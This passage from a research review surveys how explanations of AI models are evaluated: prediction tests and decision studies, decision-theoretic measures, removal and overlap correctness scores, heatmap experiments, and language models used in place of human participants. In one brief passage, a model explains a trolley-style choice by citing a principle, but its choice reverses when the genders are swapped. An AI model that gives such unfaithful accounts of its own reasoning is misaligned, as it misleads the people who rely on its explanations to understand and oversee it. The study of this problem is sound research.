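The special highlights are less certain to succeed at real conferences. The researchers had edited each summary to contain a detail found only in the right article, and sentence matching is well suited to finding such a detail. But a conference paper has no single correct reviewer, and a reviewer's suitability may not show up in any one sentence.

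Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, conclude from the fraud and matching studies that existing explanation methods are not useful for decisions. Two tasks are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and one of them used substitutes for both the job and the people who do it. The paper is more persuasive when it recommends starting from what people need to know for a particular decision, without assuming that an explanation of the model will supply it.

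### Is prediction at least a minimum requirement?

One reply to these results comes from Baer and colleagues, who use prediction tests. They accept that success on a prediction task may not carry over to decisions, but they call the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement". They argue that if explanations don't help people predict an AI even in a simple, controlled setting where people have no other knowledge to go on, those explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

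This is right about explanations that are supposed to help by teaching people how the model behaves, but explanations can also help in other ways. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets people check the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Tracing the path is much quicker than solving the maze, and shows whether the AI is right. But the path doesn't help you predict what the AI will say about the next maze, so it would fail a test of forward simulation. Similarly, the special highlights in the matching study didn't explain the model at all, yet they helped people more than SHAP did.

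Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 comparisons from published studies. They look for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the comparisons, and all five show complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 show no complementary performance, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score.

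The pattern is striking, but the sorting depends on judgement. The table classifies written reasons for logic questions as impossible to verify, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that written explanations of LSAT questions raised people's accuracy well above the AI's. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. If a chart helped loan officers catch some of the model's mistakes but left them slightly less accurate than the model alone, it would still count as a failure in the table.

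For many decisions, people also can't verify the model's answer when they decide. A loan officer can't check today whether an applicant will repay over the next three years, however good the chart is. She may have only her knowledge of lending and of the model to rely on, and in that case being able to predict the model might matter more.

The other reply is that decision studies also have a weakness, because they don't separate understanding from reliance. Baer and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying birds with an AI's help. People may have misunderstood the AI, or they may have trusted it less and ignored good advice, and their accuracy is consistent with both possibilities.

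The same confusion can make an explanation look better than it is. If a loan model is right 85% of the time and officers 65%, anything that persuades officers to follow the model will improve their decisions. By always following it, they could score 85% without knowing when it fails. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, think something like this happened in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's decisions. People became more willing to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and the AI was far better at the task than they were. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, explanations of single predictions improved neither people's accuracy nor their sense of when to trust the AI.

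So a decision study can show that an explanation was useful without showing why. The reason matters if the model gets worse, because loan officers who had only learned to follow it would approve more bad loans. Researchers can learn more by measuring both how well people predict the model and how well they make decisions, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. If they had measured only people's price estimates, they couldn't have told whether people had failed to learn how the clear model worked or had learned it but not made better estimates.

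### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, want researchers to start with the decision an explanation is meant to support. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible, because the explanations may have been poor or people may already have been doing nearly as well as anyone could.

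Their method starts with the decision problem: what the person can do, what facts she is uncertain about, how good each action is given the facts, and how often different cases come up. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5 either way. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

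The method then compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows all the relevant statistics and always takes the action with the best expected score. This gives three quantities:

theoretic value = ideal score using all the information about each case − ideal score using none of it

complementary value = ideal score using all the information − ideal score using only people's unaided decisions

behavioural value = people's actual score with the explanation − their actual score without it

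Suppose 70 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, and the score is the number of correct decisions. Someone who knows nothing about individual applicants does best by approving them all, and gets 70 right. An ideal reasoner with every file gets only 85 right, because nobody can foresee every illness or divorce. The theoretic value is the difference, 15. If unaided officers, who have the files but not the chart that serves as the explanation, get 76 right, the complementary value is 9, which is the most any chart could add by helping them use the files better. If officers get 78 right with the chart, its behavioural value is 2. The chart has achieved two-ninths of the possible improvement, which is more informative than the two-point gain alone.

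An ideal reasoner gets no benefit from most explanations. The bank's software computes the chart from the application and the model's output, so someone who has both, and can draw every conclusion that follows from them, learns nothing new from the chart. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation computed from those two things. Such explanations can be useful only because people are not ideal reasoners and miss things in the application that a chart might help them notice.

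For this reason, they also disagree with Fok and Weld. An explanation that doesn't let an officer check the model's answer might still help her use what she knows better. For example, if a note says that the model is often wrong about self-employed people, she can't use it to check a particular refusal, but it might help her decide when to rely on her own judgement.

Guo and colleagues apply the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. The researchers say they could have used their analysis to predict this before anyone ran the experiment. Such predictions would save a good deal of effort, but it is easier to show that they work when the result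 is already known.

The other was Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They did poorly without explanations, so there was plenty of room to improve. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 (95% interval from 3 to 10), so most of the benefit seems to have had little to do with what the explanations showed. A behavioural value measures how much an explanation helped, but researchers still need a placebo or a test of understanding to find out how it helped.

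The ideal scores can also be hard to calculate. Every X-ray is different, so a program could memorize the right answer for each one and appear perfect. The researchers prevent this by grouping similar cases together, but the ideal score then depends partly on how they group them. In their biopsy example, the doctors' decisions came from applying rules to written radiology reports, so the complementary value they calculate illustrates the method better than it describes real doctors.

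A more basic objection is that some good explanations don't improve any decision that a researcher can score. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the proposal by Jessica Hullman, a reader imagines an AI that advises a student not to study physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department treats women badly. The student might enrol anyway, out of indignation. The AI judges decisions by regret, so by its measure the explanation has made hers worse. But the explanation gave her information she had every right to consider, and she values more than avoiding regret.

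Another reader points out that a radiologist who is responsible for the outcome may refuse to use a tool that gives no reasons, however accurate it is. An explanation could then be useful because it leads more people to use the tool, even if it slightly worsens the decisions of those who would have used the tool anyway. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision problem wrongly. She adds that exploring such cases is not what makes most research on explanations vague, and that this research struggles to state clear goals even when the decision is easy to define.

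## Whether computed scores of correctness predict human understanding

Researchers never try most new explanation methods in a prediction test or a real decision. Instead, they usually compute a score for how correct an explanation is. This score is a good substitute only if people learn more from explanations that score higher.

### Two ways to compute correctness

One approach is to remove features from the input and watch the model's output change. If a chart is right about what drove a loan refusal, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output a lot, and removing the ones it ranks lowest should change it little. The degradation score compares the two. For each number of features removed,

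difference = model's confidence after removing the lowest-ranked features − its confidence after removing the highest-ranked ones

and the score is the average of these differences.

Suppose the bank's model is 90% confident in refusing an applicant, and the chart ranks the loan amount first, debts second and years in the job last. The software removes a feature by replacing it with the average for all applicants. When it removes features from the top of the ranking, confidence falls to 60% without the loan amount and to 40% without the loan amount and debts. When it starts from the bottom, confidence falls to 88% without years in the job and to 70% without years in the job and debts. The two orders differ by 28 points after one removal and 30 after two, so the score is the mean, 0.29. A chart with the ranking upside down would score −0.29.

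The other approach is to measure how much the explanation overlaps with a region the researcher knows to be important. For example, the class of a 200-point curve might depend on a peak 30 points wide. If a heatmap highlights 30 points and 21 of them are on the peak, the share of highlighted points on the peak is 21/30, or 70%. Another common measure divides the overlap by the number of points that are highlighted, on the peak or both, which gives 21/39, or 54%. A third, the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest point falls inside the region, so this heatmap would score either 100% or 0%.

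Overlap and removal scores can disagree because the model may not use the region the researcher expects. Colin and colleagues' husky classifier relied on the background, so a heatmap that highlighted the snow could score well on removal but zero on overlap with the dog. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes the opposite mistake, in which people wrongly conclude that a heatmap is correct because it highlights the object they expect.

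Removal can also cause problems. If the bank's software removed debts by setting them to zero, the model's input would describe an applicant with no debts, not one whose debts are unknown. Colin and colleagues mention the related criticism that removal scores favour explanation methods that use the same replacement value internally.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared overlap scores with removal scores on artificial curves. They trained two neural networks to sort the curves into two classes, one of which had a stronger or longer pattern. Overlap scores were higher for that class in seven of eight datasets, but removal scores were higher for the other class in six. Across individual curves, the correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.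 Most of the reversal came from one of the networks. With the other, both scores were usually higher for the same class, so their agreement seems to depend on the model as well as the explanation.

Language models' explanations raise a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that optimising a model to improve one correctness score for its step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve others. Mayne and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which removal and overlap scores do not measure.

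### Do higher-scoring heatmaps help people more?

Colin and colleagues computed a removal score for each of the six heatmap methods in their study and compared it with how much the method had helped people predict the classifiers' outputs. They found no clear link, or if anything a slightly negative one, since the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the best by removal score. But six methods on the two tasks where heatmaps helped give only twelve data points, too few to show that more correct heatmaps are worse for people. Poor correctness also didn't seem to explain why heatmaps had failed with foxes.

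A method's usefulness also varied between tasks. The Saliency method was tied for least helpful on the husky task and for most helpful on the leaf task.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what matters in an image as well as where it is. A heatmap can correctly highlight a fox's ear without showing whether the classifier responds to its shape, colour or size. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in many other ways.

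Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, examined overlap scores, which measure how much a heatmap overlaps a box drawn around the object in an image. Their 320 lay participants judged whether an image classifier's label was right, some with heatmaps. For the two heatmap methods tested, the correlation between overlap scores and people's accuracy was never above 0.22. People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it themselves.

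This is weak evidence against overlap scores. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of heatmap, so accuracy for a single image was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise could hide a moderate correlation. The researchers also left out images that the classifier had labelled wrongly, so the right answer was always to accept the label, and better-placed heatmaps might still help people catch mistakes.

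Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared computed scores with participants' ratings and performance. The 166 participants had a background in information technology, and each saw heatmaps from one of three methods. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three images of one kind of object, with heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object, then predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

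| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for further images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed scores on which it came first (out of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. People performed best with Grad-CAM, but Guided Backpropagation came first on the most computed scores. Three of the seven scores were meant to measure correctness. Guided Backpropagation did best on two of these and Grad-CAM on the third.

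Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for the further images it was statistically clear only against LIME. It may also have had little to do with correctness, because the methods were displayed differently. Kares and colleagues followed the usual practice of drawing Grad-CAM's colours over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none. They showed the original photograph above every heatmap to reduce the effect of this difference, but people still had to match the two by eye.

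Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better when a heatmap had better scores. One removal score and the overlap score were linked to better estimates for two methods each, but several other scores were linked to worse ones. These links are hard to trust because they rest on only 12 kinds of object. Someone who estimated 75% every time would be nearly right about some objects and far off about others, whatever the heatmaps showed. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between objects, so the links are probably less certain than reported.

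### Deliberately wrong explanations

Some researchers have deliberately shown people incorrect explanations. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, attached misleading explanations to an AI's correct advice on logic puzzles, and these led people to misjudge the advice. Baer and colleagues describe two similar experiments. The bird-classification study mentioned earlier found the most harm among non-experts. In the other, incorrect explanations made people worse at recognising architectural styles, both with the AI's help and on their own afterwards.

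So a clearly wrong explanation can do harm, but these experiments, like other decision studies, don't separate understanding from reliance. They also compare right explanations with nonsensical ones, so a developer who raises a correctness score from 0.80 to 0.85 can't learn much from them.

People don't always notice when an explanation is wrong. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people rated a model's good explanations 5.37 out of 7, spurious ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. The faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in the model's predictions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested whether 50 people could tell from saliency maps which of two concepts mattered more to a network, using networks for which the researchers roughly knew the answer. They chose the right concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were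 very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

### Moving the highlight by exact amounts

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were and measured the effect on forward simulation. They made each 200-point curve by adding a 30-point pattern to a random line. The curve was Class A if the pattern was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The random line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the pattern without help.

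A heatmap showed which part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the highlight was centred on the pattern. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the pattern. They added the same kind of noise to every heatmap, so only the highlight's position differed between groups.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers assigned them to the groups at random. Each person predicted the class of 20 curves and saw the AI's answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed visible during the test, but they didn't reveal the answer because they showed only where the pattern was, not whether it was a peak or a valley. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

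| Overlap with the pattern | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

People's predictions were significantly worse with heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct ones. They were also worse at 70% than at 85% (p = .006).

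A study can miss a real effect, so where Baer and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy, they also ran a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in twenty. They could rule out a loss that large between 70% and 55% overlap (p = .001), where accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 3.2.

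The comparison between 85% and 100%, which matters most to a developer deciding whether to improve a fairly good method, was inconclusive on both tests. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so the true effect could be nothing or nearly three extra mistakes in twenty. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of .173, but scores in the fully correct group varied much more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points, they would have needed roughly 125 people per group instead of 51.

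Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already only 4.4 points above guessing, so it could hardly fall further. From 100% to 70%, the results fit a steady decline just as well.

The task itself probably explains why people did so badly even when more than half of the highlight was still on the pattern. A highlight that has slid halfway off a peak shows mostly a rise or a fall, which could also be part of a valley. Losing 30% of a saliency map of a dog might matter much less.

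### Who learned from the correct heatmaps

The people who saw fully correct heatmaps fell roughly into two clusters, one with high accuracy and one near chance, so their mean of .690 describes them poorly. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, while the others were guessing even with fully correct heatmaps.

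Baer and colleagues can't say why so many people failed with a correct heatmap. A few may not have understood what it was for, since six people in that group described only the highlighting when asked what pattern the AI used. Others may not have tried very hard.

Only 14 of the 51 people named the right pattern, and 12 of those were among the 23 good predictors. Of the other 11 good predictors, nine named a wrong pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to match shapes under the highlight without working out the rule, or they may have known the rule and struggled to put it into words. At 85% overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves correctly. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as naming the pattern, so some of the other nine may have understood less than their answers suggest.

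Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the fully correct group, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct, and even then mainly among people who predict well.

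At 70% and 55% overlap, nearly all the variation in accuracy was probably luck, which no rating could track. If everyone had guessed on all 20 curves, the standard deviation would have been about .11, and the actual figures were .131 and .125. In the 85% group, people did differ in how well they predicted, but their ratings still mostly failed to reflect this. However, with about 50 people per group, each correlation is uncertain by more than .2 in either direction.

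The ratings fell as the heatmaps got worse, but not by enough. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, even though people predicted no better than chance.

### What the experiment adds and where it stops

Colin et al. and Kares et al. compared heatmap methods that differed in appearance and complexity as well as correctness. A less correct heatmap might have helped people more than a correct one because it was less cluttered and easier to read. Baer et al. changed only the position of the highlight, so they can attribute the drop in accuracy to correctness. Their result is compatible with the earlier ones, since the methods in those studies may have differed too little in correctness for its effect to show.

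The experiment shows that correctness matters, but not that computed scores predict understanding. Baer and colleagues knew the true region and set the overlap themselves. A developer with a real neural network has to estimate correctness, usually by removing features, and in the 2025 study of artificial curves, removal scores predicted overlap poorly. An explanation method could therefore raise its removal score without highlighting the true region any more accurately.

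The study also had no group that saw the curves without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the heatmaps at 70% and 55% were useless or drew people away from the pattern. The simulated AI used a single rule about one part of each curve, whereas a real model may combine many features. A real explanation method may also make errors other than shifting the highlight sideways.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined counterfactual explanations rather than heatmaps on curves. It found that common computed scores were only weakly related to people's ratings, and that combining several scores didn't reliably help. It didn't test whether the scores predict how well people simulate a model.

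Baer and colleagues' experiment used a simulated AI that was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. A real model can be wrong, and an explanation can then be correct about the model but wrong about the task. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that when an AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. If the bank's model refuses a good applicant because of her debts, a chart that accurately shows this reason might help a loan officer predict the next refusal, but it might also persuade the officer that this one was justified.

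## Using AI models in place of human participants

Baer and colleagues needed 200 people to compare four versions of one heatmap. Comparing ten feature attribution methods on six datasets would take thousands of people, and most of the methods might not help anyone. Some researchers therefore give the prediction test to another AI model, with and without each explanation, and use its scores to guess which explanations would help people.

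Testing explanations on a language model costs much less than testing them on people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran a language model through 24,560 versions of such a test for about $7. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, paid 80 people $2.50 each, or $200 in all, to compare four conditions on one task. Researchers can also repeat a test on a model as often as they like, which makes the scores very precise. But the scores measure the model's performance, and drawing conclusions about people from them requires a further argument.

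### When a model's ranking carries over to people

A model can score far higher than people and still be useful, as long as it ranks the explanations in the same order. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compares this to measuring the temperatures of two rooms, each with its own badly calibrated thermometer. The warmer room still gives the higher reading if the thermometers' errors differ by less than the temperatures do.

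For a given explanation, the model's error is its score minus people's score. The order is certain to survive if

difference between the model's two errors < difference between people's two scores

Suppose loan officers predict 70% of a bank's decisions correctly with chart A and 64% with chart B. A language model that scores 95% with chart A and 85% with chart B is off by 25 and 21 points. These errors differ by 4 points, less than the 6-point gap between the officers' scores, so chart A still scores higher. A model that scores 90% and 92% is off by 20 and 28 points. These errors differ by 8 points, more than the officers' gap, so chart B scores higher.

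Checking this condition requires testing people, because it includes their scores. It still shows when to be suspicious, because a small error can reverse the order of two explanations if people do almost equally well with both. Gaps in human studies are often small. In Warren and colleagues' drink-driving study, for example, counterfactual and causal explanations were only about two points apart.

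### Training a model on the explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained student models to imitate a teacher model. All the students learned from examples of the teacher's outputs, and some also received explanations during training. None received explanations during the test, so an explanation couldn't give the answer away. The researchers measured the value of explanations by how much they improved the students' predictions of the teacher's outputs, which is simulation gain with a model as the participant.

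Explanations written by people helped the student models, which is some evidence that the method works. Attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each word, were the most effective of the automatic explanations. The differences between explanation methods were moderately to highly consistent when the researchers varied the set-up. But the student models that learned best adjusted their own attention to match the explanation, so attention weights may have helped them for reasons that don't apply to people such as loan officers.

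The results can also depend on the kind of stand-in. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared trained student models with an AI judge, a language model that reads the explanation and predicts the answer without further training. The two largely agreed on which models' step-by-step reasoning was most helpful, but for feature attributions written out as sentences, the correlation between them was weak or negative. Each correlation seems to rest on three models and two closely related scores, so the disagreement is only weak evidence that the choice of stand-in matters.

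Chen, Johnson and colleagues call their method SimEvals. For each kind of explanation, they train a small model, or "agent", on what a participant would see and on the right answers, then test it on new cases. If the agent does much better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains information useful for the task.

The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict the output of a model that classified people by income, and the human scores came from Hase and Bansal's students. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 crowd workers per condition. In one, participants saw a model's price for a piece of furniture and said whether the price would rise if the furniture were longer. In the other, they judged whether an income model's training data had a particular fault, in which the average age replaced some high earners' real ages.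 A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so each effect can be displayed directly.

| Task | Explanation | Agents' accuracy (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94–100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchor | 89–95 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82–89 | 70.7 |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 93–100 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 53–65 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 54–64 | 45.7 |
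| | None | 52–60 | 48.6 |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 76 | 48.0 |
| | None | 67 | 40.7 |

The ranges for the first two tasks cover agents trained on different numbers of examples. The agents always scored higher than people, usually by a wide margin, but where they did far better with one explanation than another, people did better with it too. Small differences didn't carry over to people: agents trained on the most examples predicted furniture prices slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse with it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such small gaps.

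The comparison for the first task is weaker than it looks because the agents and the students took different tests. The agents could see each item's explanation while predicting its output, and could probably work out most outputs by adding up LIME's weights. Hase and Bansal's students couldn't see explanations during forward simulation, and their scores average forward and counterfactual simulation. The other two comparisons are fairer, since people and agents saw cases from the same set.

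People may do worse than agents partly because explanations can mislead them. An agent learns from the right answers, so if SHAP scores don't help, it can learn to ignore them. Pilots with people revealed two problems that agents would not have revealed. In a pilot of the furniture task, the instructions said that a positive score meant the measurement contributed to a high price. Many participants concluded that making the item longer would raise its price, which doesn't follow. The researchers shortened the instructions for the main study. People in the pilots also struggled with three or more features, so the researchers cut the furniture's features to two, height and length.

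### Language models as predictors

SimEvals requires a new agent for every kind of explanation, whereas a language model can take the test by following written instructions. ConSim uses language models this way to evaluate concept-based explanations, which describe a model's decision in terms of broader ideas that researchers extract from patterns inside the network. For example, a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies might have a concept that researchers label with the words "dentistry" and "teeth".

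The test follows the same plan as a human study. The language model first reads a description of the task, which may include the concepts that matter for each class. It then reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, the concepts behind each output. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong.

Scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable, so Poché and colleagues treated each setting's ranking of the explanation methods as a vote and combined the votes. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first, while two other methods did worse than no explanation. The researchers say that testing with language models doesn't replace studies with people, but can help to justify paying for one.

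Mayne and colleagues used language models to test self-explanations. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had 18 models answer and explain. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, served as predictors and had to say how the model that had given the explanation would answer a similar question. The similar questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids strange combinations such as a medically impossible patient. The measure is

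normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, meaning that they remove 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% is also a gain of 30%, but the measure is weaker here because one percentage point of random variation in accuracy changes the gain by ten points.

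Self-explanations from the 18 models raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that wrote them that another model couldn't supply.

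However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The smallest models' explanations misled the predictors most often, but roughly 6% to 9% of the larger models' explanations still did.

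No person took this test, so the gains reflect how much information the explanations contain and are only weak evidence of how much of it a human reader would use. A loan officer might skim the explanation, misunderstand it, or find it so convincing that she stops thinking about the new case.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

A predictor can also score well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated ConSim with new language models and extended it to feature attributions and written rationales. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the explanations made little difference to the predictions.

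The researchers first gave the predictors only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. The predictors still matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs on several datasets. The test was balanced so that half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, which means that always giving the true label would score only 50%. To reach 70%, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably, the same ambiguous texts misled both the predictors and the classifier.

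In the clearest case, film reviews, the predictors judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. When they had only the class names, more than 90% of their answers matched a review's true label. Only about half matched the classifier's output, whether or not the predictors had explanations.

For three of the four language models, adding concept-based explanations generally raised scores by only one to three points, and written rationales didn't reliably help. Scores for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, fell when explanations were added. A plainly bad explanation could do as well as a good one. For a classifier that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, two methods both scored 71.2%, although one described the dentist class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other offered only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against that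 class.

Telling the predictors to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, and the predictors couldn't easily solve the task by themselves.

ConSim had tried to prevent this shortcut by hiding the class names. If the outputs are called Class_0 and Class_1, a predictor can't simply decide that a biography describes a surgeon and answer "surgeon". It has to work out from the examples and explanations what each label means. But if an explanation links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon", it reveals the label's meaning, and the predictor can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

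To expose the problem, Poché and colleagues added a baseline explanation that only names the class and contains nothing about how the classifier decides. When the class names were visible, this explanation was redundant, and its score differed from that of no explanation by only 0.2 points. When the class names were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points more than the best of them and 13.8 points more than no explanation. A real method could also rise in the ranking by revealing what the classes are. Replacing the class names with synonyms in the explanation wouldn't prevent this, since synonyms reveal the meaning too.

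Explanations can also help with the task when the class names aren't hidden. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a judge predicted how language models would answer questions about a passage. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore wasn't specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models' explanations is valuable because it helps separate this general benefit from the benefit specific to the model being explained.

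Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows. They also recommend including a baseline that leaks the labels, which a method must beat to be considered good. Because Llama gave the opposite result from the other three predictors, they advise using several predictors, favouring the better ones and reporting each separately. They also advise repeating the test enough times to get stable estimates, and reporting effect sizes as well as statistical significance.

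All of their predictors were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. Larger models might more closely follow the instruction to imitate a classifier, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves, so the shortcut might not disappear.

### How closely the stand-ins match people

Hong and Roth made one of the most direct comparisons by giving the same questions to people and to an AI judge. The judge's yes/no predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guesses would match half the time. A more useful baseline would be how often two participants agreed with each other, since a judge can't be expected to match people much better than they match one another.

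The effect of explanations differed much more between people and AI judges. GPT-4's self-explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points. Across explanations from three models, the average gain was about 15 points for a stronger AI judge and about 31 for a weaker one. A researcher who tested only the AI judges would have concluded that the explanations helped a lot.

Unlike people, who always had to guess, the judges could decline to predict an answer if they thought the original answer didn't determine it. This may explain part of their gain. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored 40.5% on questions that added a relevant fact, which is below chance, so declining probably counted against it. If so, an explanation could raise a judge's score just by making it decline less often.

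Kenny and colleagues compared 14 AI models with people in five published studies, and overall the models' rankings tended to agree with people's. In one study, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to improve a model. The dashboard rankings from 12 of the 14 AI models correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of these correlations were clearly above zero. With three dashboards, even a random ranking would correlate positively half the time.

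Warren and colleagues' drink-driving study was another of the five. Language models have probably seen the formula for blood alcohol in training, so Kenny and colleagues gave them invented data with unnamed features. This was sensible, but it meant that the models and the people learned different things. People also hadn't done clearly better with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, so a model that ranked the two in the same order as people did might only have been matching noise.

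Research outside explainable AI gives similar reasons for caution. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of news headlines, with or without an AI's verdict on their credibility. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found that language models' answers diverged from people's. They recommend checking the models against human answers for every new application.

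Building human limits into the stand-in can make it more like a person. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) does this with XAIsim2real, a system for running synthetic user studies. Its simulated users can have a cognitive budget, which limits how complex an explanation they can handle. As with CoXAM, the computer model of how people reason with weights and rules, the assumptions about learning and memory are explicit, so a researcher can change one and see the effect.

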